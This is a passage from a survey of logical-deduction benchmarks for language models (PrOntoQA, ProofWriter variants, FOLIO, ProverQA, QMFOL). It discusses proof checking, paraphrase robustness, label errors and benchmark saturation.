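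Some of the rewriting is not strictly equivalent, though. In one example, "Humans are mammals" becomes a denial of the statement that if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal. Denying an if-then statement means accepting its condition and rejecting its conclusion, so the new sentence also implies that at least one thing is not an animal. The extra implication would rarely affect an answer, but researchers who were checking for equivalence missed it.

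### Ignoring the wording but not the logic

Each kind of alteration isolates something different:

| Alteration | What changes | What stays the same | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names or adjectives throughout | Vocabulary | Sentence patterns and proof | No |
| Deleted sentence | Available facts and rules | Wording of the rest | Only if every proof needs the sentence |
| RobustLR contrast edit | Logical form of a rule, sometimes a fact | Nearly all the words | Often |
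| Contraposition | Form of the rules and route of the proof | What follows from the theory | No |
| Rewording by people, as in ParaRules | Sentence patterns | Property words and intended logic | No |

A model can pass any test in which the answer should stay the same by ignoring the changes. A stable score on reworded problems is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the model also changes its answer when an edit breaks the proof. The small models in these experiments often failed to do this, even in familiar templated English.

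Training a model to ignore wording can make it worse at handling the removal of an essential sentence. Bao, Fu and Witbrock penalised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for responding differently to logically equivalent rules. Its score on problems with several rewritten rules rose from 0.64 to 0.99, but its score when an essential sentence was removed fell from 1.00 to 0.59. They then rewarded the model whenever its answer agreed with a forward-chaining program. This restored the score on deletions to 1.00, but the score on rewritten rules fell to 0.77. A model with eight billion parameters scored 1.00 on both, though all the problems came from a single basic template.

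## PrOntoQA: checking the steps large language models write

Most of the models described so far learned the task from tens of thousands of labelled questions. By 2022, large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could attempt it without that training. Researchers put a few solved problems in the prompt, followed by a new one, and the model continued the pattern. If the solved problems included intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, the model wrote out its own steps before answering.

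A prompted model sees only a few problems from the generator, so it has much less chance to learn the generator's shortcuts. However, it may already have learned a lot about the things a problem mentions. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA to control for that knowledge and to let a program check every step the model writes.

### A single line of categories

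The generator arranges three to ten categories in a line, each contained in the next, and gives some of them properties. The categories usually have invented names, such as "wumpus", so the model can't know anything about them. The program then places an individual in one category and walks up the line for the required number of steps. Here is a small problem in this style:

- Every tumpus is a rompus.
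- Every rompus is not shy.
- Rompuses are yumpuses.
- Yumpuses are large.
- Each lempus is shy.
- Max is a tumpus.
- True or false: Max is shy.

Max is a tumpus and therefore a rompus, and rompuses are not shy, so the answer is "false" and the proof has depth 2. Both steps use modus ponens, which applies one rule to one fact and is the only kind of inference the benchmark needs. PrOntoQA's logic is simpler than RuleTaker's because no rule has two conditions and each problem has only one proof.

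The sentence about lempuses blocks a shortcut. Without it, only one sentence would mention shyness, and a model could copy the answer from it. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, answered almost perfectly when they left such sentences out. They therefore added a rule that gives an unrelated category the opposite property.

This fix leaves a smaller shortcut, because the unrelated category appears nowhere else in the problem. In both of the invented-category problems that the paper prints in full, a reader could find the answer by ignoring the rule about the category mentioned only once. The models' low scores on long problems suggest that they didn't use this shortcut. Grading the written steps also makes it less useful.

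### How a program marks the steps

The sentences come from a simple grammar, so a program can parse each sentence the model writes into a formula. The program then checks whether the formula follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The table shows how the program would mark some possible steps in the problem about Max.

| Steps so far | Next step | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a tumpus | Max is a rompus | valid and part of the proof |
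| Max is a tumpus | Max is not shy | valid, but skips a step |
| Max is a tumpus | Every tumpus is not shy | valid, but needs a way of combining two rules |
| Max is a tumpus, Max is a rompus | Max is a yumpus | valid, but leads away from the proof |
| Max is a tumpus | Max is a lempus | invalid |

A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the problem to the right conclusion, even if the model also wrote useless or invalid steps. The strictest of the paper's four scores allows only steps of the first kind in that path, while the loosest also allows skipped steps and combined rules. Even the strictest score is looser than ProofWriter's exact matching.

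The program is stricter about wording, and marks any sentence it can't parse as incorrect. A ProofWriter model cites sentences by label, but a PrOntoQA model has to write its own steps, so a sound step would fail if the program couldn't parse it. The eight solved problems in each prompt presumably helped by showing the model which kinds of sentences to use. PrOntoQA also can't test whether models still deduce correctly when the text is freely reworded, because a simple grammar has to be able to parse its sentences.

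### Valid steps in the wrong direction

Saparov and He ran their main experiments in September 2022, with 400 problems for each combination of settings. Only the strongest InstructGPT model did better than chance. It did well on one-step and three-step proofs but had trouble with five-step proofs when the sentences were in the reverse of the order the proof needed. In that setting, 54.5% of its proofs were correct by the loosest standard.

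The individual steps were much better. In the five-step problems with invented categories, about 93% of steps were valid by the strict standard and about 6% were invalid. The published percentages add up to slightly more than 100%. Most failed proofs first went wrong at a valid step that led away from the conclusion.

In one example, the question was whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. The model correctly inferred that Alex is a dumpus, and one rule was that dumpuses are not hot. Instead of applying that rule, the model continued up the chain of categories to the last one. With no rules left to apply, it invented one, concluded that Alex is feisty, and answered "true". Saparov and He describe this as a failure of planning. The model sometimes returned to the correct proof after a wrong step, but this became less likely the longer it had been away from it.

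The paper describes the accuracy on the hardest five-step problems as no better than chance, which understates the model's ability because the 50% chance level applies to answers, not proofs. In the Alex problem, two rules apply at each of the five steps, so random choices would complete the proof once in 2⁵ = 32 attempts, or about 3% of the time. A model that gets 54.5% of such proofs right must be choosing its steps with some skill.

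Two attempts to improve the model's planning had no clear effect. Accuracy was 56% when the researchers drew 40 chains of thought for each problem and selected the one with the most support, and 55% when the solved examples showed how to explore a dead end and back out of it. Each experiment used only 100 problems, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Saparov and He also found that answer accuracy matched the looser proof scores fairly well across their 48 experiments, and they concluded that it was a suitable measure of reasoning. But they compared averages for each experiment, which can agree even if some right answers come with bad proofs and some wrong answers with good ones.

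### Real, false and invented categories

Saparov and He also wrote problems about real categories. In some, the rules were true, such as "All cats are carnivores". In others, the program arranged real category names at random, which produced rules such as "All mammals are cats". Both versions used the same logic as the problems about invented categories.

InstructGPT did slightly worse with false rules than with invented categories. It did much better with true rules, and its accuracy with them didn't fall when the proofs grew from three steps to five. The researchers attribute this to the model skipping steps by using facts it had learned in training. For example, a model that has learned that cats are vertebrates can reach that conclusion without going through carnivores and mammals.

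All the true problems came from three hand-written hierarchies, so this advantage might be larger or smaller for other subjects. Still, rewording a problem to be about real animals might make it easier for a model without improving the model's deduction.

### More rules and bigger proofs

*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Saparov, Pang and colleagues, extended the test to six rules of deduction. They called the new version PrOntoQA-OOD, for "out-of-demonstration", because the test proofs could differ from the solved examples in the prompt. It also replaced the true-or-false question with a statement to prove.

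The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Google's FLAN-T5. When the prompt demonstrated the rule needed, most of the models could use it reasonably well. The table shows the results when the prompt demonstrated only the other five rules.

| Rule | Example | Did models use it without a demonstration? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Max is a rompus and rompuses are kind, so Max is kind | To some extent |
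| Joining with "and" | Max is kind. Max is small. So Max is kind and small | Yes |
| Splitting an "and" | Max is kind and small, so Max is small | Yes |
| Adding an "or" | Max is kind, so Max is kind or small | Yes |
| Proof by cases | Max is a rompus or a lempus. Both are kind, so Max is kind | No |
| Proof by contradiction | If Max were a rompus, Max would be kind. Max isn't, so Max is not a rompus | Only GPT-3.5, by another route |

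FLAN-T5 is an exception, as it could learn only modus ponens and splitting an "and" even from demonstrations.

Proof by cases and proof by contradiction both require supposing something that the problem doesn't state. GPT-3.5 avoided this in the contradiction problems by applying the rule backwards in one step: rompuses are kind and Max is not kind, so Max is not a rompus. Proof by cases has no such substitute. In one failed attempt, the problem stated that Max belonged to one of three categories, and GPT-3.5 picked one of them.

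Saparov and colleagues also made the proofs bigger than those in the prompt, in three ways:

- **Deeper proofs.** After seeing only proofs of depth 2, the models did worse as the depth rose to 5. But they mostly also did worse when the solved examples were equally deep, so much of the decline came from the difficulty of the problems themselves.
- **Wider proofs**, whose steps combine more statements. Models coped fairly well with splitting longer "and" sentences. Only GPT-3.5 could also join more statements than it had seen in the examples.
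- **Mixed proofs**, which use several rules. In all but three comparisons, models did about as well after seeing each rule separately as after seeing mixed proofs. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trouble when a proof needed four kinds of rule.

Simple examples sometimes worked better than examples as complex as the test. The trained models, by contrast, usually scored best after training on the same kind of problem as the test.

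GPT-3.5 performed best, though the researchers could not confirm its size. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did only about as well as LLaMA, with 65 billion, and FLAN-T5, with 11 billion, did worst. These four models also differed in their training, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Within the GPT-3 family, Saparov and He had earlier found that proof accuracy rose considerably between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters.

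### The same test on later models

These results are now dated, and two papers have repeated the original PrOntoQA test on newer models. Both used false rules about real categories, with 100 problems at each depth from 1 to 3. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) compared models from December 2023 and August 2024. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) added models from June 2025.

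The next table compares prompts that explained forward chaining with prompts that gave no advice on method. "Complete" is the percentage of correct answers that came with every fact and rule the proof needs. Tokens are the word pieces a model writes, and the table gives the average number per answer.

| Model | Year | No advice: correct (%) | Complete (%) | Tokens | Forward chaining: correct (%) | Complete (%) | Tokens |
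|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 47.0 | 9.0 | 20 | 69.0 | 60.5 | 542 |
| Gemini (original) | 2023 | 48.0 | 0 | 3 | 72.0 | 66.9 | 388 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83.0 | 1.0 | 2 | 95.0 | 96.3 | 311 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73.3 | 59.7 | 88 | 98.3 | 97.3 | 423 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 83.0 | 77.0 | 316 | 97.3 | 97.0 | 455 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 300 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 706 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 94.3 | 99.0 | 1,812 | 97.0 | 100 | 2,025 |
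| o3 | 2025 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 891 | 100 | 100 | 1,295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 98.7 | 100 | 214 | 100 | 100 | 1,262 |

The earlier paper concluded that progress had stalled, because no 2024 model did significantly better than GPT-4 once the prompt gave some help. The gains on prompts without advice came from models that had started writing out steps unprompted. But GPT-4 had already scored between 94% and 99% with the more helpful prompts, so later models had almost no room to score higher, and the test may have missed any progress they made.

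According to the later paper, "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, brought a significant improvement in 2025. The improvement is clearest without advice, where scores rose from 73–93% in 2024 to 94–99% in 2025. With forward-chaining prompts, scores differ by only a few points between the two years. The perfect score for o3 is based on only 123 of the 300 problems, because failed requests and limited resources cut some experiments short.

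The 2025 models also wrote far more. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 got 94% right using about 92 tokens per answer. DeepSeek R1 got 91.7% right using 1,790, although no problem needed more than three steps. The extra text clearly made the answers more complete. Without advice, GPT-4 usually wrote only "True" or "False", while nearly all the 2025 models' correct answers included every step of the proof.

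GPT-4's 83% is remarkable for a model that wrote almost nothing. It is unclear from the scores whether it worked out short chains without writing them down or used a shortcut, such as ignoring the category mentioned only once.

A response can be complete, in that it contains every necessary statement, without reasoning from one statement to the next, so the researchers also checked the order of the steps. When they told GPT-4 to reason backwards from the question, 98.7% of its answers were right, but only 45.7% of those had the steps in the requested order. For DeepSeek R1, that second figure was 96.7%.

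### When the models reword their own steps

Paraphrase made these tests harder to mark, because the newer models phrased their steps in many ways and a strict grammar would have rejected much sound reasoning. For the later paper, McGinness and Baumgartner wrote 118 search patterns to recognise different wordings and reviewed 835 responses by hand.

Even the final answers were hard to mark. The researchers used the last "True" or "False" in each response and counted refusals and unclear answers as "False". The two papers report the original Gemini's accuracy with step-by-step instructions as 62% and 40.7%, although they probably scored the same responses, since the token counts match. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence.

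Reading the problems, by contrast, was easy. In another experiment, small models with 10 to 14 billion parameters only translated each problem into a standard format, and the logic solver Z3 did the deduction. These combinations scored between 98.3% and 100% with at most about a third of the computation DeepSeek R1 needed. If models this small can translate the sentences almost perfectly, larger models have no trouble reading PrOntoQA's English.

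### Two kinds of saturation

Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish two meanings of "saturated". In the first, the benchmark has reached its ceiling because the best two or three models score around 95% or more. In the second, it has stopped separating models because most of them score above 90%. They argue that a benchmark is obsolete only in the second case, just as an exam is still useful if a few students get top marks but not if nearly everybody does.

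PrOntoQA with up to three steps meets both definitions. The three models from 2025 scored at least 94% without any advice, and seven of the nine models in the table scored at least 95% with forward-chaining prompts. The generator can produce longer proofs, but adding a few steps would probably not make the problems hard for recent models. GPT-5 made no mistakes on Roy and colleagues' SimpleLogic-style problems, which needed up to 11 steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* tests even longer chains on models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026.

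Asking for proofs can separate models that answer equally well. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored between 87.6% and 91.5% in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's comparison on MATH 500, a set of mathematics questions graded by the final answer. On one of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own tasks, which requires a formal proof, the models scored 35%, 49% and 94% respectively. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the proof requirement may not explain the whole difference.

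### What a theorem prover found behind right answers

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, automated the marking without requiring the model to use fixed sentences. They collected 10,830 responses from ten models to problems in PrOntoQA-OOD, ProofWriter and the human-written FOLIO. GPT-4o translated each problem and response into formal logic. The theorem prover Vampire then checked whether each step followed from the problem, and whether the correct steps together settled the question.

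Checking the steps divides right answers into four groups. The best have a complete proof and only correct steps. The others have a complete proof but also a wrong step, only correct steps but no complete proof, or a wrong step and no complete proof. In one ProofWriter problem, GPT-3.5 had to judge the statement "Fiona is not big". It proved that Anne is big, which is irrelevant, and still gave the right answer. Conversely, GPT-4o once derived the correct conclusion with no wrong steps and then gave the wrong final answer.

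On PrOntoQA-OOD, models trained to reason at length and ordinary models had similar answer accuracy, but ordinary models such as Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right answer without a complete proof. More than 96% of responses from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had only correct steps and a complete proof. On ProofWriter, even the reasoning models left some proofs incomplete or invalid.

However, the similar answer accuracy on PrOntoQA-OOD means little, because every statement in that dataset is true and a model that always answered "true" would score 100%. Comparing the models on this dataset therefore requires checking their steps.

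Vampire checks each step of a proof against the original problem, not against the steps before it. A model that jumped straight to the right conclusion would therefore get credit for a correct step, and that step alone would be enough to pass. Some passing proofs may therefore have large gaps. A sound argument may also fail because the model left an obvious premise unstated and never restated the conclusion.

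The method is still much better than asking a language model to judge the steps. Zheng and colleagues labelled the steps in a sample of responses by hand and scored each method by macro F1, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "true", "false" and "unknown" and has a maximum of 100. The theorem prover averaged 94 on PrOntoQA-OOD and 91 on ProofWriter, whereas GPT-4o as the judge scored 48 and 49.

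Translation is the weak point. The method failed to process about 1% of responses on each templated dataset but 32% on FOLIO, mostly because GPT-4o mistranslated the freer prose. For example, it dropped details from long sentences or used different symbols for the same idea. Other failures came from FOLIO problems with incorrect labels.

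## FOLIO, ProverQA and QMFOL: deduction in freer prose

In a templated problem, a program writes both the formula and the sentence, so the two always agree. When the English is freer, a theorem prover can still work out what follows from the formulas, but someone has to make sure that the sentences mean the same thing as the formulas. Otherwise a model can read the English correctly, reason correctly, and still be marked wrong.

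People wrote the English text in FOLIO, and language models wrote it in ProverQA and QMFOL. All three use the open-world assumption, so a statement can be true, false or unknown.

### Problems written by experts

*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,430 questions about 487 short stories. Each story is a theory in English whose sentences are also translated into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some". Computer science students and researchers spent 980 hours on the dataset, or about 40 minutes per question.

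Writers took ideas for some FOLIO stories from random Wikipedia pages. For others, a program chained classic syllogisms into an abstract pattern, and the writers chose real subjects for it and put it into words. FOLIO has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, compared with 101 in RuleTaker.

The prose is still tidier than ordinary writing. The researchers removed ambiguous phrasing where they could, and they acknowledge that this limits the variety of the language. They also added premises that people normally leave unsaid, for example that a building in a city is also in the city's country.

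FOLIO came without proofs. For *P-FOLIO*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) had people write a proof of up to 20 steps for every question. Proofs of six or more steps took about an hour each to write.

One of these proofs is about the LaLaurie House, which turns out to be a creepy haunted house. All creepy haunted houses are mansion houses. The statement to judge is that if the house is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, then it is not a mansion house. This is false, because the house is a creepy haunted house and therefore a mansion house. Yet the first eight steps of the proof show that it isn't a skyscraper, which matters only if "either ... or" means "one but not both". RuleTaker's rules contain no "or", so they avoid this ambiguity.

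### Problems worded by a language model

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, built ProverQA, which has 1,500 questions. Its generator works in three stages:

1. The language model Llama 3.1 70B writes a short background story about a named person or animal.
2. A program starts from the statement in question and works backwards, adding rules and facts that support it. The theorem prover Prover9 calculates their truth values.
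3. The language model chooses properties that suit the story and puts each formula into English.

The model writes two versions of each rule, one about everybody and one about the individual, and uses the general one only if it agrees with common sense. For example, most people are neither musicians nor poets, so the rule "either a musician or a poet, but not both" applies only to a man called Sawyer.

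Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, a separate project from *Beyond Correctness*, wanted finer control over difficulty. Their generator makes 2,880 problems that involve only properties, with no relations between individuals. It builds the logic like this, with letters for properties:

1. It makes a chain of the required depth, such as A → B and B → C.
2. It widens the chain by adding conditions and alternatives, which might give A ∧ D → B and B → C ∨ E (∨ means "or").
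3. It works out what the rules imply together, here A ∧ D → C ∨ E.
4. It chooses facts and a statement that produce the required label. If everything is D and nothing is E, then "everything that is A is C" is true and "something is A but not C" is false. If everything is both A and D but the theory doesn't exclude E, then "everything is C" is unknown.

The generator can then add up to 20 irrelevant rules. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking chooses meanings for the letters to suit a topic, such as food, and writes the sentences in English. It then translates them back into logic, and the theorem prover Vampire recomputes the label. If the label has changed, the model rewrites the English.

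The table shows one question from each benchmark.

| | FOLIO | ProverQA | QMFOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key premises | Tom is a wild turkey. There are six types, and Tom is none of the first five. | Buster is obedient or playful, "but not necessarily both". Buster is playful or loving, or both. | Perishable food served hot is not sour, or has a property that other premises exclude. All food is perishable. |
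| Statement | Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey (the sixth type) | Buster is loving | Food served hot is not sour |
| Stored label | true | true | true |
| Check on the logic | Inference engine | Prover9 | Construction method and Vampire |
| Check on the English | Human review | Names and properties must appear in the sentence | Translation back into logic must give the same label |

QMFOL has the strictest automatic check but also the most formulaic English. Its instructions prescribe openings such as "For every food item", so the vocabulary varies much more than the sentence patterns.

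### When the English and the formula disagree

The ProverQA question about Buster is mislabeled on a plain reading. Buster's other habits show that it is well-trained and therefore obedient. In the gold proof, this means Buster isn't playful and so must be loving. But "not necessarily both" allows Buster to be both obedient and playful, so it doesn't follow that Buster is loving. The answer should be "uncertain", ProverQA's word for unknown. Prover9 could not have detected this error because it works on the formula, which presumably means "one but not both".

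Another published question depends on a synonym. The premises imply that Sawyer is "skilled at dancing", and under another rule he is a successful dancer if he has "good dance skills" and charisma. The gold proof treats the two phrases as the same property. Most readers would too, but a strict reasoner would answer "uncertain", as with "smart" and "intelligent" in the altered RuleTaker problems.

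One of the two solved examples in Qi and colleagues' test prompts contradicts itself. Its premises imply that Paola is not skilled in mathematics, but they also state that she is either skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, and "surprisingly, she is actually both". The language model seems to have added this last phrase to show that the "or" allows both. A few examples can't establish an error rate, but they show that a fluent sentence can change the logic.

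QMFOL's translation back into logic should catch many such changes, but it can miss a mistake if a second mistake cancels it or if the label stays the same. Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 problems by hand and found no inconsistencies, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

The check also doesn't detect when two properties are related in meaning. In one QMFOL problem, a premise makes every natural number a multiple of 2, and the question is whether no natural number is a Mersenne number. The stored label is "unknown", but DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking answered "true" because Mersenne numbers (one less than a power of 2) are odd. That answer is right if "Mersenne number" has its usual meaning. The researchers count it as an error caused by outside knowledge, but their own instructions require the properties to be independent of each other, and these two are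 not.

### Wrong formulas in FOLIO

Human review did not prevent such errors either. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked FOLIO's validation set by hand and found incorrect formulas in 117 of 275 entries (42.5%). Of these, 29 had faulty notation and 88 had well-formed formulas that did not match the English. They also judged 49 sentences ambiguous.

Schoelkopf and colleagues used an inference engine to verify that the formulas agreed with the labels. But when Brunello and colleagues ran the Z3 solver on the original formulas, its answer differed from the stored label 18% of the time.

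The researchers corrected only 17 answer labels, which they give as 8.4%, so the 42.5% figure is not the share of questions with wrong answers. The 8.4% fits a total of 203 validation questions, the number *FOL2NS* (2026) counts in FOLIO, rather than the 275 entries.

The widely quoted gains of 11 to 23 points also concern formulas. The researchers asked three models to translate FOLIO's sentences into logic and counted a translation as correct if it was equivalent to the stored formula. The table shows the percentage of correct translations.

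| Model | Original formulas | Corrected formulas | Corrected, without ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |

Almost half of the apparent mistakes by Gemma, the strongest of the three models, disappeared on the corrected test. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, which also gave the models a corrected list of symbols. Even so, Gemma mistranslates far fewer than half of all natural sentences, the rate its original scores suggested.

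The effect on question answering is smaller but still matters. If 8.4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reasoner would score only about 92%.

### The same models on templates and prose

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five recent models, mostly smaller and cheaper versions, on about 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models first reasoned briefly in words.

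| Model | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.5 | 87.1 | 82.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100 | 96.0 | 76.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.0 | 72.9 | 76.9 | 59.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 93.8 | 83.5 | 71.9 |
| Average | 99.5 | 87.0 | 80.9 | 65.0 |

The lower averages on the two prose benchmarks can't be attributed to natural wording alone, because the logic and length of the problems also differ. PrOntoQA, on which models already score near the maximum, has two possible answers instead of three and needs only one kind of inference. ProverQA's hard questions take six to nine steps, and some require inferring that a condition is false because its conclusion is false.

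ProverQA also includes irrelevant premises and shuffles the order of its premises. Qi and colleagues tested the effect of both without rewording any premise that the proof needed. Removing the irrelevant premises raised GPT-4o's score on the hard questions from 50.0% to 57.4%, and putting the remaining premises in the order of the proof raised it to 62.4%.

ProofWriter and FOLIO are easier to compare, and the average score is only six points lower on FOLIO. Gemini did better on FOLIO than on ProofWriter, and Grok did equally well on both. Wrong labels could account for the whole difference. A model that answered 87% of FOLIO questions correctly would score only about 80% if 8.4% of the labels were wrong, and the measured FOLIO average is 80.9%. This calculation assumes that the 182 FOLIO questions in the test have the same error rate as the validation set. Such a small gap is very weak evidence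 that models fail on natural text, but it doesn't show that prose is as easy as templates, because FOLIO's logic is different too.

Canoğlu and Qara also had the models translate each whole problem into logic and let Prover9 do the deduction, which measures reading more directly. The models averaged 100% on PrOntoQA and 97.2% on ProofWriter, but 77.5% on FOLIO and 71.5% on ProverQA. Prover9 makes no errors in deduction, so most of the losses must come from the translations, the labels or missing background knowledge. Prose is harder to translate than templates. However, one inconsistent symbol can make a formal proof fail, while a model reasoning in words can overlook it. On FOLIO, the models did better in words than by translation.

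Their own method combines the two. The model first writes a proof in words, and Prover9 checks each step separately. If the model's answer is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to settle the question from the premises and the verified steps. This raised the average to 88.4% on FOLIO and 78.8% on ProverQA. Across all four benchmarks, it corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct ones wrong.

In most of the corrected cases, the model had evidently interpreted the English well enough for a prover to complete the deduction, but it either did not complete the deduction itself or did not rely on the result. On ProverQA, the models answered "uncertain" 47.4% of the time, although the labels were balanced. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, as "uncertain" would be for Buster.

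### New topics and irrelevant sentences

QMFOL is a cleaner test because it uses the same logical structures in four topics, so only the vocabulary changes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

| Model | Food | Animals | University | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 97.5 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
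| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.6 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 93.5 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 84.7 | 79.0 |

The topic made almost no difference to the two best models, even though the chains have up to 20 rules. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking scored almost 19 points lower on mathematics than on university life. It got about 17% of the mathematics problems wrong despite solving the same logic in all three other topics. The researchers attribute these errors to outside knowledge. The Mersenne problem suggests that some of them come from flaws in the benchmark, but the other models faced the same problems and their scores fell much less relative to other topics.

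Longer text alone seems to do little harm. Qwen3-32B, a weaker model, scored 76.7% with no added text and 75.7% with meaningless filler. Its score fell to 50.4% when the generator instead added 20 irrelevant but related rules, which were about as long as the filler.

Hoppe and colleagues found a similar contrast between reasoning in words and translating into logic. They put one, two or four irrelevant sentences before the premises in LogicBench, a set of short everyday problems that each test a standard inference rule. The added sentences were encyclopedia facts, extra rules such as "All dresses are clothes", or truisms such as "True is not false". They mainly hurt the methods that translate the text into logic. Counterfactual versions of the problems, which negate a premise and so reverse the answer, hurt every method. These versions test whether a model follows the premises when they conflict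 with its prior knowledge, not whether it can handle paraphrase.

### Several ways to say the same thing

Varied wording makes it harder for models to translate text into logic. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy fell from 51% to 24% when the researchers diversified the wording of the same problems. The models often gave one idea several symbols. For example, a model might use different symbols for "skilled at dancing" and "good dance skills", so a solver would treat them as unrelated properties and be unable to complete the proof. Telling the models to use consistent symbols, with examples, did not reliably solve the problem.

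Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested models that answer the question themselves. They adapted the ProverQA generator, kept the facts and question of each problem, and replaced its rules with logically equivalent ones. Applied to rules about Nora, their three kinds of change would look like this:

| Change | Original | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Material implication | If Nora is kind, then she is smart | Nora is not kind, or she is smart |
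| Double negation | Nora is smart | It is not the case that Nora is not smart |
| De Morgan's law | Nora is not both cold and kind | Nora is not cold, or she is not kind |

When a problem mixed these changes, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B fell by up to 20 points, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt raised Gemini's score on the mixed problems from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowered Qwen's slightly.

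Liu and colleagues argue that the models fail mainly because they don't recognise equivalent logic, not because the rewritten problems are harder. As evidence, they compare two rewritten versions of the same problems. Between these versions, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. The gap between these figures equals the difference in accuracy between the versions, so the similar figures show only that the two versions were about equally hard overall. Both could still have been harder than the original.

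Better evidence comes from Qwen, which changed 19.2% of its answers between two rewritten versions, compared with 2.6% when it answered the same questions again, so the form of the rules clearly mattered. But the rewriting also changed the deduction, because "Nora is not kind, or she is smart" requires eliminating an alternative instead of applying an if-then rule. Few people would reword a rule this way in conversation. Rewording in the passive voice, which does not change the deduction, had much less effect on the models that Gu and Chen tested.

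The form of the question can also affect accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports 29.2% accuracy on questions that begin "Does it not follow that", where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was at least 48.8% on every other form. A score so far below chance suggests that the models read the phrase as "Surely it follows?", as many people would.

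In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) used a safer way to produce natural wording. They generated problems with PrOntoQA's grammar, had GPT-4o reword them, and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged, revising the prompt until they found no errors. Their task is to guess a missing fact or rule, so it requires induction and abduction instead of deduction. For instance, if Amy, Sally and Polly are all cute cats, a good hypothesis is that all cats are cute.

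All seven models scored above 80% on the simplest problems of this kind, so they could evidently read the reworded sentences. Accuracy fell as the hierarchy of categories grew, although the wording was equally free throughout. The scores don't carry over to deduction, and the main results include no comparison with the templated originals. Applying the same rewording method to PrOntoQA would give pairs of deduction problems that differ only in wording.

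### A representation shared by prose and symbols

If a model reasons independently of wording, its internal activity should be similar for a proof in English and the same proof in symbols. Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for this similarity in five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters.

They gave each model pairs of proofs, one in English, such as "Tweety is a bird. All birds can fly. Therefore, Tweety can fly", and the other in symbols. At each layer studied, they averaged the model's internal vectors over each proof. They then used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method, to find the 32 directions in which the English and symbolic averages varied together most closely. The researchers call the space spanned by these directions a logical subspace.

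They then strengthened this part of the model's activity while it reasoned in English. If *h* is the internal vector at one layer and *Ph* is its projection onto the subspace, the new vector is

*h′* = *h* + λ‖*h*‖ · *Ph* / ‖*Ph*‖

where λ sets the strength of the change and ‖ ‖ means length. Accuracy rose for every model on all four test sets, which came from FOLIO, PrOntoQA and ProofWriter. The gains over ordinary step-by-step prompting ranged from 1.6 to 11.0 points. The largest was on PrOntoQA, where Phi-3-mini improved from 59.6% to 70.6%. Putting three solved examples in the prompt often helped as much or more, especially on ProofWriter.

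These gains show that the shared directions help with reasoning, but not that they represent only logic. Both proofs in a pair mention the same things, such as Tweety, birds and flying, so the method could pick up shared subject matter as well as shared structure. Fang and colleagues find that the subspace contains both. Separating them would require pairs with the same logic but different subjects, such as QMFOL's problems about food and animals.

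## Training large language models on synthetic rules

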